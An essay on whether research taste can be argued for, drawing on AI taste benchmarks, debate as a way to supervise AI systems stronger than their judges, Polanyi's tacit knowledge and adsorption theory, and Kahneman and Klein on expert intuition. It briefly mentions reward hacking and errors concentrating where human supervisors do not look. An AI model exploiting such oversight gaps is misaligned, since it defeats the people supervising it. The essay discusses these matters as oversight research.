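# Whether research taste can be made legible through explicit argument

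## What research taste is and what it would mean to argue for it

Research taste is the skill of judging, before the results are known, which problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists have long used the phrase about one another. It now comes up often in artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems have become good at writing code and running experiments while people still mostly decide what the experiments are for. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

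People disagree about what research taste consists of. It may consist of reasons that an expert can state and a less expert person can weigh, in which case an outsider can judge an argument for a research direction. Or it may be largely tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words and perhaps cannot. An argument for a direction would then leave out most of the knowledge behind the choice.

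### Choosing, designing, interpreting

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, divides research taste into the abilities to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Working researchers constantly face decisions that require each of these abilities.

A team has trained language models to answer biomedical questions by searching through papers. The training has worked, but the model scores 57.2% on questions in their original wording and only 44.9% on paraphrased ones. The team could give the system tools that scientists use, such as following citations and rating the reliability of sources, or it could add points at which a human expert approves or redirects the search. Both options are sensible, and the results don't show which is better. The team is choosing a research direction, a line of work that takes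 months or years. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) takes the example from a real paper, which recommended the tools, and the human-expert option from a similar paper.

Designing an experiment is a smaller decision. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn describe, a researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The final score counts every language equally, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. The worked example starts with a deliberately dull experiment that nobody would expect to win, which gives every later idea a baseline to beat. It gives all nine languages equal shares, does no filtering, and repeats the Zulu text until it fills its share.

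When a later idea slightly beats an earlier one, a researcher has to decide whether the gain is real. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether a gain was real.

Other writers define research taste differently. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, separate strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Neel Nanda, in *My Research Process*, uses the word for all the intuitions and judgements that guide a project, especially where feedback is slow. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, use it for choices about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. These definitions overlap a good deal,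 but the standards used to measure taste do not.

Jaffe and Sherburn give every participant the same problem and scoring rule, then measure how much computing time each needs to reach a given score. On that measure, the best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. But they fix the problem in advance and say explicitly that they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Kanke lets AI models propose their own small experiments and then runs all of them, including the ones the models ranked last, so the outcomes are known. However, three AI auditors still vote on how valuable each experiment was.

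Other benchmarks use human choices instead of outcomes. Trehan and Chopra compare a model's choice with the direction that a paper's own authors recommended, but do not claim that the authors were right. Zhong and colleagues compare AI proposals written from the literature up to 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, use the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. *TIGER* (2026) goes furthest and treats taste as one researcher's own preferences among candidate ideas, so two people can disagree completely and both have taste. A model that does well on any of these benchmarks has learned to choose as particular people do, but no benchmark here establishes whether those people chose research directions well.

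### Debate and the missing answer key

The same gap causes trouble for debate, a method of supervising AI that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than the debaters, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The winning system receives a reward, and training makes whatever it did more likely next time. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer can still recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging truthful behaviour in systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors.

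Computer code shows the mechanism at its best. One system writes a program and defends it, and a critic objects that the program fails on a particular input. The judge does not need to be a great programmer to trace what the program does with that input. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this kind of exchange on code and logic puzzles with five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the objection as a claim to verify. Where it didn't, the critic was no better than the judge, who treated the objection as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are not many. Still, when an expert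 says that a project looks promising, it matters in the same way whether others treat the statement as a claim to verify or as testimony.

Elasky and colleagues could tell when their judges were wrong because they could run the programs. Nobody can check a research direction this way when choosing it. Citations arrive years later, and Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research showing that citations reflect author visibility and venue prestige more than the quality of the work. Even years later, a team usually can't compare its chosen direction with the one it turned down, because the rejected direction usually produces no results. A good direction can also look bad if the work is done poorly.

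Models may work less efficiently when they don't know how their work will be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Most research on debate has used tasks with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves tasks without automatic evaluation to future work, while noting that supervision would be most valuable there.

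*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy", terms that come from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone is harmless. For example, hardly anyone can specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily and can supervise a machine that does the same. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper lists steering a body of research among them, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

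All four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate. They worry about plans to hand over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to AI systems. If people reward research that looks right to them and their judgment is faulty, training concentrates the remaining errors where people do not look. Debate could help by breaking a large claim into subclaims that a judge can assess one at a time. But some subclaims will be fuzzy, such as how much a given experiment bears on the question. Debate still helps if each subclaim is easier to judge than the whole claim, and Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how often that holds.

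Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion that people are systematically bad at steering research. It is mainly historical examples, above all the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. They also grant that physicists recovered from such errors by testing and revising their ideas.

Leike is more relaxed in *Alignment is not solved*. He agrees that research taste is something "we don't know how to evaluate reliably", and reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much of a year's work at Anthropic. But he writes that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's research time, and that AI systems could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the findings afterwards. That seems right for quick experiments, but less convincing for directions that take a year to produce anything to filter. A decision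 made in an afternoon can also commit a team for that long. Baig and colleagues similarly write that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources.

### A project that "smells wrong"

For a judge to decide such a question by argument, the expert has to give reasons, and "reason" can mean three things. A *stated reason* is what people say when asked why they judged as they did. An *operative reason* is what produced the judgement, whether or not they can report it. A *checkable reason* is one that someone less expert can test or weigh without taking the expert's word for it. A judgement is *legible* when the expert's stated reason is also the operative one and the judge can check it.

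A supervisor might hear a student's plan for the coming year and say that it smells wrong. The student wants to build a lie detector for language models by collecting honest and dishonest answers, recording the model's internal activity during each, and training a small program to tell the two apart.

"Smells wrong" barely qualifies as a stated reason. It describes the supervisor's reaction and no feature of the project, so the student has nothing to fix or dispute. When pressed, the supervisor says that there are too few examples. That is a proper stated reason, and anybody can check it by counting. But suppose the student comes back with ten times as many examples and the supervisor likes the plan no better. Then the number of examples was not the operative reason, only what came to mind when the supervisor had to give an answer.

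Suppose a colleague goes through old projects with the supervisor and works out that the reaction arose because the plan resembles four earlier ones that failed. This reason is operative, and the supervisor can now state it. But it is not checkable by the student, who never saw the four projects, cannot tell whether the resemblance is deep or superficial, and must again take the supervisor's word.

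Another hour of questions might reveal that in all four projects, different people had written the honest and the dishonest examples, and the detector had learned to recognise the writers. The student can test for that by trying the detector on honest and dishonest answers from a single writer. If this is what bothered the supervisor all along, the judgement has become legible, and a judge who knows little about language models could follow the dispute.

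A judge can accept a complete proof without knowing what led the expert to the conclusion. Arguments for research directions are never complete, though, so the expert's operative reason matters. People consult an experienced supervisor largely because of a record of good calls, and that record is a reason to trust whatever process produced those calls. It doesn't justify the same trust in reasons the supervisor makes up afterwards, and a debate that rewards such reasons would train AI systems to produce more of them.

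A legible judgement can still be wrong. The argument for the aether was easy to follow: every known wave travelled through a medium, light was a wave, so light travelled through a medium too. A judge could have checked each step against the physics of the day and still backed the wrong research programme.

### How tacit is tacit?

People who call taste tacit may be making any of three claims, which have very different implications for debate. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's slogan that we know more than we can tell fits all three.

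The weakest claim is that the knowledge is *unasked*. The expert could give the reasons but hasn't, because colleagues already share them, time is short, or nobody has asked. An hour's conversation would bring out the reasons, and a debater could ask the questions.

A stronger claim is that the knowledge is *unreportable* by the expert, though an investigator can find it. The supervisor's four failed projects are an example. The investigator might watch the expert at work, or compare many judgements and look for the cues, the features of a situation that the expert responds to, consciously or not. Statistics can do part of this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes AI models that learned to predict scientists' ratings of hypotheses, and concludes that the nuances of taste "are not ineffable, but can be statistically captured". This shows that a pattern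 exists but does not put it into words, so a judge who hears only that a model predicts approval still has only testimony.

The strongest claim is that the knowledge is *inexpressible*, meaning that no statement by anyone, expert or not, could convey it to a person without the relevant experience. *Two rules for good research taste* comes close to this claim. It describes a racing heart or a clenched throat on meeting certain ideas, a reaction much like "smells wrong", and holds that nobody can effectively pass taste on without direct experience. But it also describes taste "in broad strokes" and sets out patterns that make problems good or bad. Some of the knowledge can therefore be put into words, though it remains open whether those words would help a newcomer choose better problems.

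Why an expert's knowledge has gone unstated can be tested, at least partly. If experts give their reasons as soon as somebody asks, the knowledge was unstated only because nobody had asked. If they cannot, but an investigator extracts cues that make novices better judges, the knowledge was unreportable but not inexpressible. Inexpressibility is much harder to establish, because a failure to find the words may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough or in the right way. The cases that follow, from neonatal nurses and chess masters to mathematicians and AI safety researchers, are grouped by which of these three explanations the evidence supports.

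## Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge and his own rejected theory of adsorption

The idea that some knowledge is inexpressible owes most to Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian physical chemist who moved into philosophy in middle age. In 1921, he gave a talk in Berlin on his theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber were in the audience, and both rejected the theory, but it turned out to be largely right. Polanyi later used the episode to support his philosophy, though it fits that philosophy less well than he thought.

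### From clues to a whole

People recognise a friend's face at once but struggle to say how. They rely on the nose, hair colour and cheekbones to see the face, without studying those features. Polanyi called their awareness of the features *subsidiary* and their awareness of the face *focal*, and he held that all knowing runs *from* clues *to* a whole. Walter Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* illustrates the distinction with the same example.

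This explains why experts often go quiet when someone questions them. In a 1962 paper on tacit knowing, Polanyi wrote that people can tell what they are attending to, but may be unsure or quite ignorant of what they rely on. Attending to a clue doesn't help, because it then stops working as a clue. For example, a reader who stares at the individual letters of a sentence loses track of its meaning.

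That explains well why people cannot report their clues while using them. But somebody may still be able to list the clues later, as the colleague did for the supervisor who had a feeling that something was wrong with a project.

The claim that tacit knowledge is inexpressible rests on a further argument of Polanyi's. He counted the act of combining clues as part of tacit knowing, so even a complete list of clues would leave something out. Adding a rule for combining them would not fix this, because applying the rule also takes skill. Gerald Holton's *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science* (1992) quotes Polanyi's example of a frog, which biologists have to pick out informally before they can write down the relations that make it up.

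The argument is sound, but it shows only that no argument works on a judge who has no skills at all. A judge who can already recognise frogs, count examples and follow an inference may have all the tacit knowledge needed to follow a particular argument. Holton also remarked in passing that nobody could "yet" teach a computer to recognise faces. Computers have since learned to do it from examples, without anyone writing down the rules.

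### Advice that only helps the skilled

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi called the rules of an art *maxims*. A maxim can guide people who are able to fit it into their practical knowledge of the art, but it cannot replace that knowledge.

In his 1962 memoir *My Time with X-rays and Crystals*, Polanyi described the discoverer's gift as recognising a problem that is ripe for solution by one's own powers, large enough to engage them fully, and worth the effort. Few scientists would disagree, but a beginner who memorises this description still can't tell which problems are ripe.

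Polanyi thought a beginner needs a master, because an apprentice who watches and imitates picks up rules that even the master follows without knowing them. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) concluded that nobody can state the methods of science explicitly, so scientists can pass them on only as artists pass on an art.

Polanyi got a lesson of this kind when he arrived in Berlin in 1920, hoping to study the speed of chemical reactions. Haber, who directed the Institute of Physical Chemistry, told him that reaction velocity was "a world problem" and that he should "cook a piece of meat" first, meaning that he should prove himself as a craftsman. Polanyi gathered that the problem was not yet ripe and in any case too large for him, which was a fairly specific reason but one a newcomer had no way to check.

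Polanyi's director, Reginald Herzog, gave him the smaller problem, a puzzling X-ray photograph of plant fibres, and Polanyi soon explained it. Three years later he returned to reaction rates. Mary Jo Nye's *Michael Polanyi (1891-1976)* describes his research in that field as his best known. Haber's advice therefore seems to have been good, but Polanyi needed an experienced person to turn it into a specific project.

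### How anyone can see a good problem

Polanyi's most direct argument about research taste starts from a puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Searching for the solution to a problem looks absurd, because if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi argued that people can know things that they cannot yet tell. To see a problem is to sense that scattered facts are connected before understanding how. The problem is good if the facts really are connected, and original if nobody else can see the possible connection. On this view, a scientist who picks a good problem already has tacit knowledge of something hidden. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote similarly that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

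In *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974), the philosopher Michael Bradie objected that the puzzle can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. A simple case supports him. Someone looking for a factor of 8,051 knows how to recognise one, by dividing, without already knowing that 83 is a factor.

However, this reply works best for problems that come with a test. Nobody has a test for whether a problem deserves years of work, so researchers have to rely on something else to choose, which Polanyi called an intimation.

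An intimation isn't yet knowledge, though. Holton complained that Polanyi never quite admitted that intimations are wrong more often than not, although he must have noticed it as a working scientist. Holton thought that a major scientist is, almost by definition, someone whose intimations come true often enough. If so, an outsider learns little from knowing that a scientist has an intimation, and needs the scientist's whole record, including the intimations that proved wrong. Historians mostly write about the ones that proved right.

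### What scientists can say about merit

Polanyi did think that scientists could say a good deal about what makes a contribution valuable. *The Republic of Science* lists three criteria, which are plausibility, scientific value and originality. A plausible result agrees with what scientists currently believe about nature. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He thought that the accuracy and scope of physics make up for the dullness of lifeless matter, and that biology's more interesting subject matter makes up for its lower accuracy. Originality is how much a discovery surprises scientists. Plausibility and value encourage conformity while originality encourages dissent, but Polanyi gave no formula for weighing them against each other.

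Polanyi illustrated plausibility with an experiment that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. He concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it. They had judged well what to work on, though the only reason they could give was that the result didn't fit.

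Polanyi also doubted that scientists could argue their way to a list of promising directions. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its committees to name neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had signed the original proposal, called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". Polanyi preferred to appoint the best available scientists, whatever they worked on. Manchester had done so with four successive professors of physics, who specialised in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays.

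His proposal replaces arguing about research directions with judging people. But he had thought the committees' task pointless from the start, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that nobody could do it better.

### Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi mostly wrote as if tacit knowledge were all of one kind. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided it by what prevents people from making it explicit.

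People could describe *relational* tacit knowledge if somebody made the effort, but they may be keeping it secret or may not realise that others lack it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Cyclists can't explain how they balance, but scientists who study cycling could in principle work it out. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the sense of how to use a language properly, and Collins thought that nobody knows how to make it explicit.

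These kinds correspond roughly to knowledge that is unasked, unreportable and inexpressible. Research taste probably draws on more than one. Knowledge of which projects failed and went unpublished is relational, and somebody could write it down. A sense of what researchers in a field will find surprising seems collective, since it changes with the field and newcomers acquire it by taking part.

It can be hard to tell from outside which kind is at work. A group in Moscow under Vladimir Braginsky spent twenty years measuring the quality factor of sapphire, which reflects how slowly its vibrations die away. Western laboratories could not reproduce the results for a long time and came to doubt them. Trust returned only after Russian and Western scientists had made the measurements together. Collins took this as evidence that laboratory visits pass on tacit knowledge. But some of that knowledge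 may have been details nobody had thought to mention.

### The adsorption theory

Gábor Palló, in *Polányi kontra Einstein*, traces Polanyi's theory of adsorption to a hospital stay during the First World War, when Polanyi was an army doctor and had caught diphtheria. There he read a physics journal article by Arnold Eucken, who supposed that a force from a solid surface compresses the gas next to it. Polanyi also knew from a textbook that a Swedish researcher, Lagergren, had pictured the compressed gas in several layers. He combined these ideas with classical thermodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of heat and energy, in papers published between 1914 and 1916.

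Chemists describe adsorption with an *isotherm*, a curve that shows how much gas a surface holds at each pressure while the temperature stays the same. Polanyi assumed that the pull on a gas molecule depends only on where the molecule is. Other gas molecules make no difference, even if they lie between it and the surface. Every point near the surface therefore has a fixed *adsorption potential*, ε, which measures how strongly the surface attracts gas to that point. If φ is the volume of space in which the potential is at least ε, a single curve describes a given gas on a given solid:

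ε = f(φ)

Close to the surface, the attraction can squeeze a gas into a liquid. In the simplest version of the theory, this happens wherever

ε ≥ RT ln(p₀/p)

Here p is the pressure of the surrounding gas, p₀ is the pressure at which the gas would condense without any surface, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant.

Suppose the gas is at 300 kelvin and a tenth of its condensing pressure. Liquid then fills the volume in which the potential ε is at least 5.7 kilojoules per mole. The potential does not change with temperature, so at 250 kelvin the same volume should fill at about a sixteenth of the condensing pressure for that temperature. One measured isotherm therefore gives the curve relating ε to volume, and the curve predicts isotherms at other temperatures. According to Polanyi, such predictions agreed well with existing measurements.

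Polanyi could not say what kind of force attracted the gas, and his theory gave no general equation for the isotherm because the curve had to come from measurements. The University of Budapest still accepted the work as his doctoral thesis in 1917. He later called himself lucky that its professor of theoretical physics had been completely ignorant of the subject.

### Langmuir's rival theory and the Berlin seminar

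From 1916 Irving Langmuir, who worked for General Electric in the United States, developed a different theory. He supposed that gas molecules land on bare patches of a surface and leave from covered ones. If θ is the fraction of the surface that is covered and P is the pressure, molecules land at a rate proportional to P(1 − θ) and leave at a rate proportional to θ. When the rates balance,

θ = αP / (1 + αP)

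where α is a constant found by experiment. As the pressure rises, the surface fills up and then takes no more gas, because Langmuir allowed only one layer of molecules. The chemical forces that he had in mind reach no further than that. He backed the equation with convincing experiments, including measurements on flat surfaces of glass, mica and platinum. Polanyi had not even heard of this work when he devised his own theory, according to *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Peripheral Ignorance* (2010), Palló's longer English account of the dispute.

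When Polanyi presented his theory at Haber's institute in 1921, Haber made a point of inviting Einstein, whose praise for an early paper had helped to start Polanyi's career. Both men objected to the idea of several layers. As far as physicists knew, only electrical forces acted between molecules, and these seemed too weak to compress a gas and hold it in layers. The first layer would also screen any molecules beyond it from the surface's attraction. The potential would then change, although Polanyi had assumed it was fixed, and nothing would hold a second layer in place.

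They also criticised him, rightly, for not knowing the recent work on forces between molecules. Polanyi felt afterwards that he had barely survived as a scientist.

Herbert Freundlich and the institute's chemists, who were also in the room, took a different view. They did research on adsorption, whereas Haber and Einstein knew it from neighbouring subjects. Hermann Mark, one of the chemists, recalled that the group was quite satisfied with Polanyi's theory. They often used the same kind of thermodynamic reasoning and seldom needed the latest electron theories.

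Polanyi later described scientific opinion as a network in which each specialist can also judge neighbouring fields. In Berlin, the scientists from neighbouring fields who wrongly rejected his theory of adsorption had far more authority than the specialists.

### London's calculation and the further delay

Haber thought well of Polanyi's work on crystals and brought him into the institute in 1923 to lead a new department. Polanyi and a colleague, F. Goldmann, built an apparatus there to measure adsorption precisely. Their results were not clear enough to settle the question, and several new papers defended Langmuir.

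A better answer came from quantum mechanics in 1930, when the physicist Fritz London calculated a weak attraction between neutral particles, such as atoms of the noble gases. Electrons move about within an atom, so its charge is briefly uneven. This disturbs the electrons of a neighbouring atom, and the two atoms attract each other.

Polanyi realised that this *dispersion force* had the properties his theory needed. Molecules already on the surface do not screen it, and it reaches far enough to hold more than one layer. He and London published the argument together that year, and Polanyi thought he had finally won.

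Polanyi (1932), in *Theories of the adsorption of gases*, surveyed the rival theories for the Faraday Society, a British society for physical chemistry, but he later wrote that the paper had made no impression. Langmuir received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the same year, and in his lecture he argued against multiple layers without mentioning Polanyi. By then most scientists outside the speciality had lost interest in adsorption, so few had reason to reconsider Polanyi's theory. The physics that Einstein and Haber relied on can explain why the theory was rejected in 1921, but not why the rejection lasted after 1930.

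Chemists gradually accepted Polanyi's theory over the following decades, as they met kinds of adsorption that they could not explain without several layers. They now distinguish physical adsorption, in which weak forces can hold several layers, from chemical adsorption, in which stronger bonds hold a single layer. Langmuir's theory suits chemical adsorption, so Polanyi was too harsh when he complained to a friend that it was false but famous, while his own theory was true but unaccepted.

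### Why the argument failed

Tacit knowledge explains very little of this. Polanyi had stated his assumptions, written down the mathematics and derived predictions that others could compare with data. Haber and Einstein had a checkable reason for rejecting the theory. It followed from the physics they accepted, but that physics was incomplete. If two skilled debaters had argued the case in 1921 before a careful judge who trusted the leading physicists, Polanyi would probably still have lost.

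Polanyi came to a similar conclusion in "The Potential Theory of Adsorption" (*Science* 141, 1963). He thought scientists could not have avoided the mistake, because they need a shared view of the nature of things to work together. They must presume that evidence against that view is faulty, even when they cannot find the fault, or their journals would fill up with nonsense. This presumption led physicists to rightly ignore Rayleigh's experiment, but also to wrongly ignore Polanyi's theory.

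The outcome was less inevitable than that makes it sound. The chemist Mihály Beck, whom Palló cites, points out that the critics ignored van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neutral molecules. Chemists already knew about these attractions, because they help gases condense into liquids. Polanyi could have argued that something holds the molecules of a liquid together across many layers. The critics might have replied that this attraction was electrical too, but they would have had to explain why the first layer did not screen it.

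Accepting a theory as true is also different from *pursuing* it, which means working on it because it is promising. The screening objection was a strong reason not to accept Polanyi's theory, but the theory's fit with measurements was still a reason to pursue it, and people could see that without knowing what the force was. Haber's own institute later housed the experiments with Goldmann, so the rejection did not stop the work.

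Palló calls the objections to Polanyi's theory reasonable, since Polanyi could not explain the adsorption force and had overlooked Langmuir's work. He also credits Nye with examples of how the theory entered American textbooks, so chemists did not neglect it entirely. Nye discussed how "premature" the theory was in a chapter for *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, edited by Ernest Hook. The biologist Gunther Stent, who introduced the term, called a claim premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. Polanyi's theory fits that description only partly, because simple steps connected it to thermodynamics, but nothing yet connected it to the accepted physics of molecular forces.

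Polanyi's son John, also a chemist, was blunter. In *Michael Polanyi, The Scientist*, he wrote that the theory was rejected for so long because it failed to take account of contemporary thinking, and he called this "the price of amateurism."

Polanyi kept believing in his theory for nine years without a good answer to the screening objection, and perhaps that is the tacit part of the story. Palló connects this persistence with Polanyi's later philosophy, in which a scientist's commitment to an idea comes before the research that justifies it.

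But Polanyi also admitted that he would never have conceived the theory had he known more of the physics of the day, which suggests luck at least as much as an intimation of hidden truth. He wrote that the criticism had left his belief in the theory intact, yet his student and friend Eugene Wigner remembered astonishing him with experimental results that strongly supported multiple layers.

His X-ray work is a better example of missing tacit knowledge. In the early 1920s he calculated that the repeating unit of cellulose, the main material of plant fibres, had room for only four sugar units. This result was compatible with either one giant chain molecule or a cluster of small molecules. When he presented both possibilities at a colloquium under Haber, the audience protested from all sides, and Polanyi enjoyed the uproar.

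The chain structure was correct. Polanyi wrote in his memoir that he could have shown this from the known chemical and physical properties of cellulose, but "lacked the chemical sense" to rule out the alternative. He also failed to see that the problem was important. He made the same mistake with silk, and passed that problem half finished to a doctoral student.

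## Firefighters and stock pickers: when an unexplained judgement can be trusted

Polanyi stuck to his theory of adsorption and was largely right, but other scientists have been just as stubborn and turned out to be wrong. An outsider who hears only that an expert feels sure needs a way to tell these cases apart. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein advise ignoring how sure the expert feels and asking what the expert has had a chance to learn.

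### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Klein works in *naturalistic decision making*, the study of experienced people at work, such as fire commanders, naval officers and intensive-care nurses. Researchers in this field tend to admire experts and want to know how they decide well under pressure. Kahneman helped to found the *heuristics and biases* tradition, whose researchers compare professional judgements with outcomes or with statistics and often find them poor. Their favourite examples include clinical psychologists, stock pickers and political forecasters. The tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies in which simple formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians.

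Kahneman read Meehl's book while he was a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

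The two fields also judge expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually find experts by asking people in a profession who is best at the job, whereas Kahneman's compare experts with the best available formula. A clinician can easily be better than a novice and worse than a formula, so some of the disagreement was only apparent.

Kahneman invited Klein to work with him because they were opponents. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled that their paper took six or seven years and that people on both sides objected to the project. The paper's subtitle is *A Failure to Disagree*, which Klein, in *Conversations With Kahneman*, called "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". But they did agree on when to trust an expert's intuition.

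### A rescue from an overpass

Klein's admiration for experts began with firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and found signs that the officer had compared options at fewer than 12% of them. At over 80%, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do.

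In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. Their commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But the woman was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger her and his crew. He imagined fastening the harness from behind, but decided this would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same faults. Finally he thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders and which fastens easily from behind. He imagined using it, saw no problem and sent for one. All this took him less than a minute.

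Klein called this a *recognition-primed decision*. Experience brings a plausible action to mind, and the expert imagines carrying it out. The expert goes ahead if it seems to work, and otherwise changes it or tries the next idea, without comparing two options side by side. The commander could describe what he had imagined, but he couldn't explain why the harness came to mind first.

The ladder belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope would have been better. Klein and colleagues say they were studying how officers decide, not whether they decide correctly, so the interviews alone do not show that anyone should trust the officers' judgement.

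In another of their cases, a captain was spraying water on a fire at the back of a house when he suddenly ordered his crew out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense", but he also told the interviewers that the room had been strangely quiet and had stayed hot despite the water. So he could name the cues, and a novice could have noticed them too, though perhaps without realising that they meant danger. However, the interview took place ten years later, when he already knew about the basement, and the reasons he gave may not have been why he ordered the crew out.

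### What an expert needs to have learned

Kahneman and Klein adopt the view of the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation serves as a cue, and the cue calls up an answer from memory. This can work only if reliable cues exist and the expert has had a chance to learn them, which gives two conditions:

1. The environment must be *valid*, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues that someone could objectively identify and later events, or the outcomes of possible actions.
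2. The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Kahneman later spoke of three conditions, presumably because he counted practice and feedback separately. Even when all three hold, only people with enough talent become experts.

A valid environment may still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they win more often than bad players. Picking individual stocks is different, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Firefighters at an ordinary house fire satisfy both conditions. A skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may present cues they never had a chance to learn.

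Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often felt that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of them fell ill because he had infected them, which seemed to confirm his judgement. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback *wicked*.

Confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy or repetitive.

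Many professionals are also expert at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Financial analysts may judge well whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the professionals nor observers can easily see where the expertise ends.

### Code, experiments and directions

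Research taste probably divides in the same way. A researcher who expects a piece of code to run finds out within minutes whether it does, and repeats this thousands of times. Both conditions hold, so an experienced programmer's bad feeling about some code deserves attention. But others need this kind of judgement least, because they can run the code themselves.

Judging whether an experiment will be informative is harder. The result may take days, and people can disagree about what they learned from it. Researchers also rarely learn what the experiments they skipped would have shown. But they can get quick feedback on some of these choices. Every experiment in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks receives a score, and a researcher could practise on many such tasks in a year.

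Ordinary research careers may not teach even this part of taste very well. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed researchers descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting around a language model's safety training, and asked which had performed better in published tests. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. Individual specialists sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

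An AI system trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the same 45 right. A lead of seven could be chance, but the system also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be chance. The descriptions therefore contained useful cues that the specialists had not learned, although about two thirds of the specialists had published on the topic. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time. Predicting which method will score higher also differs somewhat from choosing the experiment that will teach researchers the most. Still, the environment here seems valid, and the specialists lacked enough practice with feedback.

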